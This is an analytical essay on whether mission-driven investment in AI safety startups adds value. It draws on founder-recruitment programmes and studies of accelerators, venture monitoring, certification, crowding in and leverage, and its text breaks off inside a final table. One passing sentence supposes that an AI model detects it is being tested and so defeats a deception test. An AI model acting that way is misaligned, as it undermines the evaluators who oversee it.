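If impact investors were finding companies that the market misses, many of them should find the work harder than ordinary investing. Brown and his Wharton colleague Katherine Klein helped survey more than 200 impact fund managers worldwide, who compared several parts of their work, such as dealing with investors and companies, with the same tasks in ordinary investing. Brown describes the results in *Impact Investing Should Be Hard*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

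Most managers who aimed for market returns said that none of these tasks was harder. Managers who accepted lower returns reported more difficulty, even after the researchers controlled for experience, fund size and how much the managers said they cared about impact. In a separate set of 135 interviews, 73% of those seeking market returns believed that impact and financial performance were strongly correlated, compared with 22% of those accepting lower returns. A manager who believes in this correlation can track a company's profits and assume that its impact will rise with them.

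Brown concludes that any competent profit-driven investor would probably like many of these investors' deals. Cole and colleagues also found limited support for the claim that impact investors fund companies others wouldn't. A Wharton brief on 222 impact funds, described in Mammoth Times' *Impact funds promote their social mission to the world* (2025), found that some funds' public statements about their social goals didn't match the attention those goals got internally. An AI safety fund could likewise have a sincere mission on its website and still invest in companies that ordinary venture capital would have funded anyway.

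The survey measured how hard managers found the work, which is only indirect evidence of what would have happened without their investment. A manager who used to be an interpretability researcher might need an afternoon to see that a startup's method is sound, while an ordinary fund would need weeks and might still get it wrong. She would truthfully report that the work was easy, even if nobody else would have funded the company. Asking managers which of their companies other funds had turned down, and at what price, would be more informative.

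## Helping a company come into being

The estimates of p so far all start with founders who are already asking for money. But an investor could start earlier, with people who could found a safety startup and haven't.

Suppose an engineer could build a monitoring company with a V of 100. Once she starts pitching, p is 0.9, so an investor who joins her round adds 10 points, ignoring any improvement to the round. But the engineer has a good job, and there is only a 20% chance that she will leave it unprompted. A programme that persuades her to leave, without giving her any money, raises the chance that the company gets funded from 18% to 90%. That is worth 72 points. If f is the chance that she would have founded the company anyway, then

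benefit of persuading a founder = (1 − f) × p × V.

If f is 0.8, the programme adds only 18 points. A high p now makes the help more valuable. If p were 0.3 and f stayed at 0.2, the programme would add 24 points instead of 72, because most of the founders it persuaded would fail to raise money. So where venture capital is plentiful, founders may be the scarce input. The formula leaves out whatever good the founder would have done in her old job.

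### Persuading people to start

Halcyon Futures began as a nonprofit and later added a venture fund. Its founder, Mike McCormick, is a former partner at the venture firm GPV. He says in The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick* that Halcyon looks for people who have founded big companies or held senior jobs, and helps them move into work on AI safety and security. It advises them, introduces them to researchers and funders, runs retreats, and gives some of them grants while they change careers. McCormick thinks such people often drift away from the field because they go to an AI safety conference, find that everyone is about 23, and see no peers.

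His main example is Goodfire, the interpretability company. Eric Ho was running RippleMatch, a startup backed by Goldman Sachs, when he began to worry about AI. McCormick asked Ho whether he would quit if Halcyon gave grants to him and RippleMatch's head of AI, and Ho said yes. Halcyon introduced the two to leading researchers at a retreat. They came across interpretability, and Halcyon invested in Goodfire's seed round.

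Ho's answer is better evidence than most programmes have, because he gave it before he quit. But this is McCormick's account. Ho was also already looking for a way to work on the problem, so he might have left a year later without a grant. He had raised venture money before, which suggests that Goodfire's p was fairly high. If so, Halcyon probably contributed more by getting him to leave his job, and perhaps by steering him towards interpretability, than by investing in the company.

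Most of the people Halcyon works with have never received a grant from it. McCormick says many are well off, and that they usually come for the network and the sense that "I've found my people". This fits the idea that money isn't what these founders lack. Their wealth also makes f hard to guess, because someone who can afford to quit a job at any time may be about to do so anyway. Only a quarter to a third of the fund's investments began with this kind of early help. The others were in companies already raising money, where the fund, like any other investor, has to worry about displacement.

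### Co-founders, customers and advice

BlueDot Impact runs a shorter programme, *Incubator Week*, for less established people. It offers pairs of potential co-founders five days in San Francisco with all expenses paid, and they don't need to arrive with an idea. The pairs work out how AI could cause serious harm, test possible remedies with experts, and pitch for a grant of up to $200,000, which BlueDot can pay within two weeks.

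The first edition, in London, had seven participants. BlueDot hoped that at least two of them would become co-founders, but it was clear by the first day that no two would start something together. BlueDot now asks applicants to bring a friend or colleague. This probably produces better teams, but two friends who already want to work together are also more likely to have founded something without the programme.

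Other organisations still try to match strangers. AI Safety Founders keeps a database of vetted founders and held a matching event in San Francisco that 50 people attended. *AI safety incubation program applications open* describes a Catalyze Impact programme in which participants test how well they work together, with mentors and a stipend for those who ask. Eleven organisations took part in the winter 2024/25 programme, and Catalyze Impact reports that some soon received initial funding. The number of matched pairs still working together two years later would be a more useful measure.

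The Safe AI Fund mostly helps people who have already decided to start a company. Ralston promises each startup weekly office hours on what to do first, how to find customers and how to raise seed money. *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, a listing for founders, also mentions introductions to venture funds and corporate partners. McKay reports that Ralston coaches founders on applying to Y Combinator too. Ralston has worked with hundreds of Y Combinator companies, so his advice is probably good, but founders who get into Y Combinator will hear much of it there. He can add more for founders who wouldn't have got in or wouldn't have thought of applying.

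An investor who knows AI safety well can offer some help that an ordinary fund would struggle to match. If an evaluation startup has only five possible customers, an introduction to one laboratory's safety team could determine whether it earns anything before its money runs out. McCormick says Halcyon's nonprofit spent two years building relationships with laboratories, lawmakers and the security chiefs of large companies, which benefit the fund. A technical adviser might notice that the startup's test for deception fails whenever a model detects that it is being tested. An investor on the board could vote against replacing a product that protects outsiders with one that sells better. If the startup wants to sell to banks, though, an ordinary security fund may well have better contacts.

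Halcyon also helps its companies hire. In *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project in which its fellows sort through thousands of people in Halcyon's database and match them with companies Halcyon has backed.

### Track records without a comparison group

BlueDot reports that 50 people have taken part in Incubator Week and raised more than $10 million from outside funders. Exona, a company from the first edition, prices the risks of AI models. BlueDot's *Announcing incubator week v2* says that Exona received a £50,000 grant, then raised more money and began hiring. McCormick counts 16 organisations that Halcyon helped start in its first two years. His later profile in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* claims more than 20, with over $300 million in follow-on funding. The Safe AI Fund's descriptions list what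 it offers but give no results.

None of these figures comes with a comparison group, such as similar applicants the programme turned away. BlueDot picked the strongest and most entrepreneurial people from its courses, and Halcyon looks for people who have already succeeded at something big, so many of them would have done well anyway. The totals also include nonprofits, which BlueDot considers the best form for much AI safety work. Two programmes can also count the same company. For example, Halcyon gave a career grant to the founder of the AI Underwriting Company, which is also in Ralston's portfolio.

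### Start-Up Chile

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) makes a much better comparison, using 3,258 applicants to Start-Up Chile, of whom 616 took part. The Chilean government launched this accelerator in 2010. It gives startups about $40,000 without taking shares, and six months of shared office space in Santiago. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than the other applicants to raise money afterwards, after adjusting for differences such as the founder's age and whether the startup had a prototype. An accelerator could easily advertise this difference as its own achievement.

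But the programme had ranked the applicants and normally accepted the top 100 in each group. Companies ranked 100th and 101st should be almost equally good, so if the money and office space matter, results should jump at the cutoff. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no clear jump in fundraising, staff numbers or survival. The advantage in the simple comparison may therefore have come from the programme picking better companies. However, crossing the cutoff raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points, because some winners declined and the programme made exceptions. This made the estimates noisy, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

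Start-Up Chile also ran a school for a minority of its participants. These founders met for 30 minutes each month with staff, other founders and industry experts, who helped them set goals and checked whether they had met them. They also represented the programme at public events and met its prominent guests. Founders pitched to judges for a place, and staff usually rejected anyone who scored below 3.6. The acceptance rate rose from 8% for scores of 3.1 to 3.5 to 54% for scores of 3.6 to 4.0, so the researchers could again compare companies on either side of the cutoff.

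This time they found large differences. For companies near the line, the school raised the chance of getting more funding by 21 percentage points. It increased the average amount raised from $37,000 to $112,000 and the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8, over up to 4.75 years. It had no detectable effect on survival. Every company in the school also received the cash and office space, so the study can't show what the school would have achieved without them. It also can't separate the effect of what founders learned from the benefit of being publicly chosen.

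Only 59 companies went through the school, and removing a single company from the data made two of the six main results statistically insignificant. Incubator Week has had 50 participants, so an equally careful study of it would have the same problem.

The companies resemble young safety startups in some ways. The average applicant had a 30-year-old founder and two or three employees, and about half had not begun a prototype. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee think the school helped borderline companies most, because founders who pitched very well already had the skills it taught. If that is right, weekly office hours should do more for two researchers who have never sold anything than for someone like Ho.

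The study provides much less evidence about V, because a safety startup could triple its funding by switching to a product that doesn't protect anyone. All the companies also existed before they had any contact with the school, so the results don't show whether a programme can turn an employee into a founder.

### Investors who visit more often

The effect of an investor's help is hard to measure because good investors also choose good companies. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, gets around this by studying companies that investors had already chosen, after new flights made some of them easier to visit. For example, until 1988 a venture firm near Boston had to change planes in Chicago to reach Anesta, a drug company it had backed in Salt Lake City. Then Delta Air Lines introduced a direct flight. If Anesta did better afterwards than companies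 whose travel links hadn't changed, the investor's extra visits might be the reason.

The researchers followed 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006. New airline routes cut the round trip between investor and company by about two hours on average for 1,131 pairs. The companies' patents then increased by 3.1%, and citations per patent by 5.8%. The chance of going public in a given year rose by about 1 percentage point, and the chance of either going public or being sold for a substantial price rose by 1.4 points. Most of the improvement came one to two years after the new route opened, and there was no sign of it beforehand. The researchers also adjusted for booms in either city, which could have attracted both airlines and inventors.

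The study had no data on the visits themselves, but in a survey of 306 people with venture capital experience, 83% agreed that a direct flight would make them visit a company more often. The companies improved only when the flight connected them to their lead investor, and the effect was close to zero when it connected them to another investor in the round. This makes it less likely that the companies were just benefiting from better access to a big city. The effect on patents was about 4.5 times as large for early-stage companies as for later ones.

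For AI safety startups, this is good evidence that a closely involved lead investor can improve a young company. It is weaker evidence about investors who make small investments, unless they do the work of a lead, as Ralston's office hours might allow. The flights changed the investors' attention only slightly, so the figures don't measure the full value of having an involved investor. Video calls may also have made distance matter less since 2006.

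All of these investors were venture capitalists, and the study didn't examine whether they cared about the companies' social effects. So a mission-driven investor who displaces an attentive lead investor but is too busy to visit could leave the company worse off.

### What the founder would have done instead

Ho left a company outside AI safety, so the field gained a founder without losing a researcher. BlueDot is more likely to draw people away from valuable work, because it seeks applicants who already work in or near AI safety, biosecurity or related fields. BlueDot's *Startup studio* estimates that only about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety, so a single experienced person can be hard to replace.

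BlueDot also writes that more talented people want to work on AI safety than existing organisations can absorb. If so, a nonprofit that loses a junior researcher to a new startup may find a good successor within weeks, and the startup will create more jobs. But having many applicants doesn't help much if the person leaving runs a team and none of the applicants has run one.

For the engineer from the start of this section, p is 0.9 and f is 0.2. The programme has an 80% chance of changing what she does, in which case her old employer loses her. The table subtracts the resulting loss of safety work, after allowing for her replacement. V here excludes her old job so that the loss isn't counted twice.

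| The founder's old job | Points lost if she leaves | Programme's effect if V = 100 | Programme's effect if V = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software company | 0 | +72 | +18 |
| Safety nonprofit with a fairly good replacement | 15 | +60 | +6 |
| Laboratory safety team with no good replacement | 90 | 0 | −54 |

Some defenders of safety startups argue that people often have less impact inside a large laboratory than outside it, because businesses and governments deploy most AI. This is plausible for the hundredth engineer on a team, who would be nearer the middle row of the table, but less so for the person who decides which safety tests a laboratory runs before releasing a model. She might still be right to leave if her employer can't or won't work on an important problem, which is one of the cases BlueDot mentions.

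BlueDot advises people to leave their jobs only when founding a company would do more good, and they can try founding for five days without quitting. So the programme can also do good by leading someone to decide against founding. Suppose the laboratory researcher was about to resign to start the weaker company, but decides to stay because of the week. Her decision preserves 90 points of safety work and forgoes a company worth 22.5 on average, but adds nothing to BlueDot's total of money raised.

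## Whether early mission-driven money draws in later venture capital

Successful startups get most of their money in later rounds, so an early cheque may matter more for the investors it attracts than for what it pays for. Crowding in happens when an early investment causes others to invest money they would otherwise have withheld. Suppose a startup needs a $15 million Series A to finish a tool for detecting deception in AI models, and its V is 100 if it closes that round and zero if it doesn't. If a mission-driven investor's $500,000 at seed raises the chance of a Series A from 40% to 60%, she adds 20 points to the expected V. This holds even if another seed investor would have supplied the same $500,000, as long as the chance would have stayed at 40% with his money instead.

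### How one cheque leads to another

Series A investors might fund the deception startup because they trust the early investor's judgment, which is called the certification effect. They may know too little about deception in AI to assess the tool themselves, but they can see that someone who understands the subject risked her own money on it.

The $500,000 might also pay for a working prototype. If the tool detects a model lying in a public test, later investors can judge the result for themselves, regardless of who funded the prototype.

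An early mission-driven investor might help a startup raise venture capital later by introducing the founders to a partner at a venture fund who would have ignored their email. Or the investor's money might keep the company alive. If the startup would otherwise have run out of cash in March and signs its first customer, a bank, in June, it can raise a round in July only if someone paid the salaries in between.

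The founders could have built the prototype and paid salaries with $500,000 from a lottery, but later investors would have learned nothing from the win. The investor's name could have impressed those later investors even if the founders had never spent her money, and she could have introduced the founders to them without investing. Almost anyone with money can pay for a prototype, but only someone whose commercial judgment other investors respect can certify a company. Mike McCormick of Halcyon Futures is in a good position to do so. MATS describes his former venture firm as managing more than $1 billion, and he was an early investor in several startups that reached valuations above $1 billion. A donor who has only made research grants would find it harder to certify a company.

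### What an investor's choice tells other investors

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Here the evidence is that a fund backed a startup, and later investors want to know whether the startup is viable, meaning that it can earn an ordinary venture return. Suppose 10% of startups are viable, and the fund backs 40% of the viable ones and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 startups:

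| | All startups | Backed | Not backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viable | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Not viable | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Share that are viable | 10% | 31% | 7% |

In symbols,

P(viable given backing) = (0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.04 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 0.31.

Learning that the fund backed a startup triples the estimated chance that the startup is viable, although most of the companies the fund backs will still fail. The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio between the share of viable startups the fund backs and the share of other startups it backs. Backing from a more selective fund that backed 4% of viable startups and 1% of the others would be equally strong evidence.

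If the fund chooses for the mission alone and backs 20% of both viable and non-viable startups, the chance that a backed startup is viable stays at 10%. Other investors then learn nothing about viability from the fund's choice, however well the fund understands AI safety. A fund that looks for companies nobody else will finance might back 5% of the viable startups and 20% of the others. Only 2.7% of its companies would be viable, and an investor who knew this would treat its backing as a warning.

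The more willing an investor is to subsidise a company through what looks like an ordinary investment, the less other investors can infer from her investment about the company's prospects. She could avoid some of this problem by keeping separate budgets for grants and for investments she expects to pay off, and disclosing which one she is using. The problem is also smaller for an investor who backs neglected companies because she understands them better than other investors do, since she still cares whether they are viable.

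*Three Essays on Social Impact Venture Capital* (Isik, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, contains some evidence that private venture funds distinguish between kinds of early funding. It uses data on 8,300 startups to compare how different kinds of venture fund respond to a startup's earlier funding. Money from angel investors, wealthy people who want a return, did more to attract private venture funds, while grants did more to attract government ones. The comparison matched similar startups but can't rule out other explanations, such as angels introducing their companies to private funds they knew.

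Certification also makes no difference to investors who have already decided. Suppose a venture fund invests only if it thinks a startup has at least a 25% chance of being viable, and the early investor's backing is as informative as in the table.

| Chance of viability before backing | Chance after backing | Does the fund's decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | No, it still declines |
| 10% | 31% | Yes |
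| 50% | 80% | No, it would have invested anyway |

An AI security startup whose founders come from a well-known security firm probably belongs in the bottom row, while three unknown researchers with an idea for a treaty verification device may belong in the top row.

Sequent builds mathematical proofs about code. The headline of Dina's article on its $2.2 million round begins by describing Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of Sequent, as the investor who led Anthropic's Series A. A venture fund could reasonably see Tallinn's backing as a good sign, because his Anthropic stake made him a billionaire. But his backing is weaker evidence of commercial promise than backing from someone who invests only for profit, because he invests partly to displace investors who don't care about safety. The headline may still help Sequent by getting investors to look at the company.

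### Staying out of the next round

An early investor can also damage a company by declining to invest again. Other investors may wonder what the early investor knows, having seen the company's accounts and met its customers. In the Bayes example, the fund backed 40 viable startups and 90 that were not viable. Suppose it normally invests again in 80% of the viable startups and 30% of the rest. If the fund invests again, a startup has a 54% chance of being viable (32 out of 59). If the fund doesn't, the chance falls to 11% (8 out of 71), which cancels nearly all the benefit of the fund's original backing.

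A mission-driven investor often has a good reason to stay out of a Series A. If several funds are competing for the round, it will almost certainly fill without her, and her money would do more good in a company that others won't fund. But other investors can't easily tell whether she stayed out for this reason or because she lost confidence in the company.

She could protect the company by announcing from the start that she never invests after the seed round. Her absence would then be equally likely for good and bad companies, so the chance of viability would stay at 31%. The risk is smaller for a fund that writes $100,000 cheques, like Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund, because nobody expects it to keep investing when a company raises $15 million. The risk is greatest when a large fund that usually reinvests decides not to.

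### Isik's test for certification

The second essay in Isik's thesis tests whether impact funds attract ordinary venture capital to the companies they back. It uses data on 55,737 venture-backed startups from 2008 to October 2022. The first round came from one of 131 impact venture funds for 1,165 of them (about 2%), and from an ordinary venture fund for the rest. Isik counted the ordinary venture investors who joined each company's later rounds and found an average of 2.34 per company.

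A simple comparison showed no real difference between the two groups. After adjusting for factors such as the company's age, industry and first-round size, companies with impact backing had about 7% fewer later investors (a coefficient of −0.07 on a log scale), but this difference was not statistically significant.

But impact funds might choose companies that ordinary investors find unattractive and then make those companies more attractive, so the two effects could cancel out. To separate them, Isik used the amount of impact funding available in each startup's country, industry and year. Two equally good startups might get different first investors because an impact fund happened to be active in only one of their markets. This method gave an estimate of 0.35, which means that a company first backed by an impact fund attracted 1.42 times as many later ordinary investors as it would have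 with an ordinary first backer.

The effect of which companies the funds choose, or selection effect, is what remains:

−0.07 − 0.35 = −0.42.

This corresponds to a multiplier of 0.66.

| | Coefficient | Later ordinary investors |
|---|---|---|
| Average company | 0 | 2.34 |
| Company of the kind impact funds choose, with an ordinary first backer | −0.42 | 1.54 |
| The same company with an impact fund as first backer | −0.07 | 2.18 |

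Impact funds seem to pick companies that would have attracted about a third fewer ordinary investors, and then make up most of the difference. The −0.42 figure is rough because the corrected estimate mainly reflects companies whose first backer depended on which funds were nearby, while the uncorrected one covers all companies.

The effect also varied in the way that certification would predict.

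| Companies | Coefficient | Later ordinary investors, compared with an ordinary first backer |
|---|---|---|
| First round at seed | 0.81 | 2.2 times as many |
| First round at a later stage | −0.04 | No significant difference |
| Younger companies | 0.63 | 1.9 times as many |
| Older companies | 0.16 | No significant difference |
| First backer experienced in the company's city | 0.95 | 2.6 times as many |
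| First backer inexperienced in the city | 0.05 | No significant difference |
| First backer experienced in the industry | 0.54 | 1.7 times as many |
| First backer inexperienced in the industry | 0.15 | No significant difference |

An expert's choice should matter most when other investors know little about a company, and a novice's choice shouldn't matter much. The gaps between the paired groups are also unlikely to be due to chance, judging by the standard errors in the thesis.

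The data can't show Isik's further conclusion, that many social ventures would have gone unfunded over the past 15 years without impact funds. The sample excludes startups that failed to raise any venture money, and attracting fewer investors in later rounds is different from failing to close the first one. The study therefore contains no information about the round formula's p for the first round.

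The study also counts investors instead of dollars, so a company with four new investors who put in $500,000 each scores higher than a company with one new investor who puts in $20 million. Impact funds tend to be smaller, and Isik cites an average deal of $4.9 million for impact investors and $8.7 million for traditional ones. A smaller first backer can fund less of the next round itself, which leaves more room for others. Some of the extra investors may therefore reflect the impact funds' lack of money rather than their good judgment.

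The correction for selection is questionable too. It works only if the local supply of impact funding affects later investment solely by changing who invests first. But impact funds may have moved into solar power, for example, just as ordinary funds were becoming more interested in it. Solar startups would then have attracted more later investors no matter who backed them first. The tables of results list adjustments for industry but none for country or year. The year matters because a startup that first raised money in 2010 had twelve years to attract more investors, while one that first raised money in 2021 had less than two. These problems could make the estimate either too high or too low.

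The results for seed rounds and experienced backers are the most relevant to AI safety. A generalist venture fund may find interpretability research as hard to assess as a clinic in a country it has never visited, and an investor who used to do such research could help it decide. The comparison is weaker for AI agent security, where many ordinary funds already have specialists and can ask customers about the product.

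### Howell's energy grants

Early funding can attract later investors even if they learn nothing from who provided it. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found that an early research grant from the US Department of Energy about doubled a startup's chance of later raising venture capital, probably for reasons other than the grant signalling the startup's quality to investors.

An earlier version, Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), covers 7,436 small companies that applied to the department between 1983 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, about ten on average, without knowing how many grants a separate office would award. This let Howell compare companies on either side of the cutoff, as in the study of Start-Up Chile. The current grant of $150,000 is meant to pay for about nine months of testing. Winning a grant raised a company's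 chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and more than two-thirds of the increase came within two years. It also raised the chance of having any revenue from 52% to 63%.

Higher-ranked winners did no better than lower-ranked winners, and higher-ranked losers did no better than lower-ranked losers, which suggests that the officials who ranked the applicants couldn't recognise good companies. Investors couldn't see the ranks, but a rational investor would have had no reason to treat a grant as evidence of quality. Nearly all of the thirty venture investors Howell interviewed agreed. Matthew Nordan, then at the venture firm Venrock, told her that these grants "have no signal value". Howell couldn't entirely rule out certification, since the grants may have impressed investors for no good reason.

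Howell found that a second grant of $1 million, which winners could apply for later, had no consistent effect on venture funding. If the first grant had helped founders by reducing how much they needed to raise, and so how much of the company they had to sell, the larger one should have helped even more. Some of the strongest companies had already raised venture money and didn't apply for the second grant, and others had already shown investors what they could do.

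That left the prototype as the most likely explanation. In the three years after the award, winners produced about 2.7 times as many patents as losers. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company trying to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 to test its equipment. Its chief executive told Howell that the testing helped it raise $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Keeping companies in business was probably a less important effect of the grants, because Howell found no reliable effect on survival.

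Howell uses a simple model to show how a prototype differs from a certificate. An investor sees a noisy sign of a startup's quality and combines it with what she knows about startups in general:

expected quality = (1 − α) × average quality + α × observed quality.

The weight α is the share of the variation in what she observes that comes from real differences in quality rather than noise. In an example with invented scores that average 50, suppose testing a prototype raises α from 0.5 to 0.9.

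| Observed quality | Expected quality without a prototype | Expected quality with a prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65 | 77 |
| 20 | 35 | 23 |

A prototype makes good companies look better and bad ones look worse, whereas a certificate makes every company that receives it look better. A prototype also works when its funder had no opinion about the company's commercial prospects. A mission-driven investor who openly accepts low returns can therefore still draw in ordinary investment, provided that her money pays for a test whose result other investors will believe.

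Several differences limit how far this carries over to AI safety. A software startup can often build a first version cheaply, so $150,000 may give investors less information they couldn't have got otherwise, though a startup that needs a lot of computing power is more like Oscilla. The officials failed to identify good energy companies, but an experienced AI researcher might still be able to identify good safety companies. Founders also give up no shares for a grant, whereas an equity investment leaves them with less to sell later.

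The grant's effect was smaller when venture money was plentiful. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of American venture deals went with a 5.3-point decrease in the effect. This suggests a weaker effect for AI companies in 2026, at least for those that ordinary funds are eager to back. However, the grants had a larger effect in cities with a lot of venture capital, especially around San Francisco. Howell calls this a puzzle. One possible explanation is that a prototype helps most where many investors are close enough to see it but have not yet decided to invest.

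### Government money alongside private money

Governments also buy shares in startups for reasons other than profit, such as jobs and innovation. In *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) found that companies with both government and private venture money raised more than those with only private money, and much more than those with only government money. Markets with more government venture funding also had more venture-funded companies and more venture money per company. Brander and his colleagues conclude that government money largely adds to private money instead of displacing it.

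This evidence is useful because it covers whole markets. If government funds had only displaced private ones, total funding shouldn't have been higher where government funds were more active. But a country with many promising startups could attract plenty of both kinds of money, and a company good enough to raise both might have raised more than average anyway.

The share of government money seems to matter. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010), an earlier paper with the same title, looks at whether 21,852 companies in 25 countries went public or were acquired. Companies that got a moderate share of their venture money from government-sponsored funds did better than those with only private money, but companies that got most or all of it from these funds did worse. The poor results came mostly from years when private venture capital was abundant.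 The good results appeared only for privately owned funds with government support, not government-owned ones.

A mission-driven investor could take this as a mild reason to share a round with ordinary investors, who will insist on a business that can survive. It is also a reason to be wary of companies that depend entirely on mission-driven money while other investors are spending freely, because ordinary funds may well have turned them down for good reason. This advice doesn't apply to companies that do valuable safety work but can't make a profit for ordinary investors, because going public isn't a good measure of their success.

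Other studies found evidence that public money displaces private money. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) found suggestive evidence of this in Canada. Howell reviews her later research in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Small grants helped young companies new to the programme, but awards to larger companies that won repeatedly seem to have crowded out private investment. Tax credits for angel investors increased the number of angel investments by about 18% with no apparent increase in high-tech startups or jobs, partly because investors claimed the credit for deals they would have made anyway.

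The same review compares two kinds of US Air Force competition. In one, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force would need, and winning raised their chances of getting venture capital. In the other, the Air Force specified what it wanted, and winning had no measurable effect on those chances. Likewise, if an early investor pays a safety startup to build precisely the evaluation she wants, the startup may build it well but fail to attract other investors.

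### Gross and net leverage

Investors often use a leverage ratio to describe crowding in, where early money draws in later funding. Gross leverage is all the money a company raises later divided by what the early investor put in. Net leverage counts only the later money that the company would not have raised without that investor. Investors usually publish gross leverage because they can calculate it from the amounts invested.

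Howell's results show how far gross leverage can exceed net leverage. A hundred grants of $150,000 cost $15 million. About 19 of the winners go on to raise venture capital, but ten would have raised it without a grant. If each raises $5 million (an invented figure), the 19 companies raise $95 million, and gross leverage is 6.3. The nine that would not have raised venture capital without a grant account for $45 million, so net leverage is 3.

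The gap between gross and net leverage can be much wider for an investor who picks popular companies. A $100,000 cheque to a startup that later raises $140 million has a gross leverage of 1,400, but if a dozen funds wanted to invest from the beginning, its net leverage is about zero. Gross leverage tends to be highest where displacement is most likely, so a fund that tries to maximise it will favour companies that don't need its help.

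McCormick's figure for Halcyon on Founder Lodge is a gross total of over $300 million in follow-on funding within two years. Granted AI lists over $350 million in 24 months. Neither source states how much Halcyon spent on the organisations it helped, so even the gross ratio of follow-on funding to Halcyon's spending is unknown. Neither shows how much of the total went to one or two companies.

Some of Halcyon's effect may have come from persuading people to start companies that ordinary funds were willing to back, which isn't crowding in because it didn't change the investors' minds. If, for example, four-fifths of the $300 million would have reached the same organisations without Halcyon, the net figure is $60 million.

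Later funding adds little to the total amount of safety work if it would otherwise have gone to another safety organization. For example, Granted AI lists Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in Halcyon's portfolio, and a donor to Transluce might otherwise have funded a different safety nonprofit. A leverage claim should also exclude money that others put into the same round. Founder Lodge lists Halcyon as an investor in Asymmetric Security's $4.2 million round in January 2026, but most of that sum could have come from investors who had already agreed to take part.

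Several investors can claim credit for attracting the same later investment. Halcyon invested in Goodfire's seed round, and NeuronFeed's *Juniper Ventures* lists Juniper, another AI safety investor, in Goodfire's $150 million Series B. If each counted the whole Series B as money it had helped to attract, their combined total would be $300 million, twice the amount raised.

### Crowding in money at the level of a fund

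Mission-driven investors can also attract money by raising a fund that others invest in. Juniper Ventures, based in San Francisco, invests only in AI assurance, which covers products that help people check whether AI systems are safe and reliable. It launched its first fund in 2024. DNV, a Norwegian company that sets standards and certifies ships and industrial equipment, then committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. The two had worked together for six months on AI safety and the governance of industrial AI. The second fund's first three investments were in Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Alien Labs, which verifies the identities of people and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems.

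Backers of Juniper's first fund could argue that their money helped bring in DNV. An industrial company in Norway would find it hard to judge dozens of tiny AI startups, but it could assess Juniper's existing portfolio. A fund can also keep attracting money this way, while a single startup can do so only until it fails or becomes successful enough not to need help.

But DNV made the $2.5 million commitment as part of a broader plan to invest in AI assurance, and might otherwise have put the money into another assurance fund or directly into startups. If there was a 60% chance that it would have spent the same sum on equally good companies, Juniper added an expected $1 million in funding. DNV also offers technical expertise and contacts in industries where failures can kill people. For a startup that wants to sell to shipping companies or power plants, these could be worth more than DNV's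 money, even if that money displaced another investor's.

### Where the later money would otherwise have gone

A common argument for founding companies instead of charities is that companies can raise money from ordinary investors that would otherwise do little good beyond earning a profit, whereas funders who care about AI safety already spend their money fairly well. On this view, a nonprofit that raises $5 million from a safety foundation takes it from other safety work, while a startup that raises it from a venture fund may only be taking it from a company that makes, for example, restaurant booking software.

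This reasoning reverses the sign of the earlier displacement calculation, because an investor who displaces other money frees it for other uses, while one who crowds it in takes it away from them. Suppose a safety company has a V of 60 and needs $5 million. A foundation supplies the first $1 million, which would otherwise have produced 10 points of benefit elsewhere. The net benefit, after subtracting what the full $5 million would have done otherwise, depends on who supplies the remaining $4 million.

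| Source of the other $4 million | Points it would otherwise have produced | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The same foundation | 40 | 10 |
| A fund that would have backed another AI security startup | 20 | 30 |
| A fund that would have backed restaurant software | 0 | 50 |
| A fund that would have backed a small AI developer in need of money | −20 | 70 |

As with displacement, much depends on whether the fund invests across sectors or only in AI. The table also covers only money, not staff. If the company needs four experienced safety researchers, attracting a restaurant investor doesn't make those researchers easier to replace.

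Ordinary investors may also reduce the company's V. One critic of the argument pointed to BetterHelp, an online therapy company whose prices had almost doubled in five years. The critic argued that investors push a company to raise prices once it runs out of new users, even though lower prices would help more people. Defenders of for-profit companies reply that big changes of direction are rare after about Series B, and that nonprofits have bad incentives too. Investors might push a safety startup to drop a feature that protects outsiders but that customers won't pay for. If that reduced V from 60 to 40, the net benefit with the restaurant investor's money would fall from 50 to 30, which would still be better than using the foundation's money for everything.

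The advantage of attracting indifferent investors depends on mission-driven money being scarce, which could change. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the next wave of philanthropic money at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two companies going public. Foundations would then soon run out of excellent grants to make. If their next $1 million produced 2 points of benefit instead of 10, funding the whole company from the foundation would yield a net 50 points, and bringing in the restaurant investor would yield 58. The gain from finding an ordinary investor would shrink from 40 points to 8.

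## Estimating additionality for a particular investment

An investor looking at one startup has to combine V, p, any improvement to the round, any later capital she attracts, and what the investment costs her. Climate Policy Initiative's *Approaches to assess the additionality of climate investments* (2018), which came out of an evaluation of a public climate programme, describes additionality as "easy to understand, but difficult to apply and measure". The arithmetic here is short, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

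### Putting the parts together

Jonathan Harris works at the Total Portfolio Project, which helps altruistic investors choose between grants and investments. In his example, which uses mostly invented numbers, a fund puts $1 million into an organisation's $2 million first round, which pays for a test of its idea. If the test succeeds, other funders will put in $14 million. He measures impact in units of the good that a dollar does at the best charities he knows of.

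| Step | Units left |
|---|---|
| Impact if the test succeeds | 14 million |
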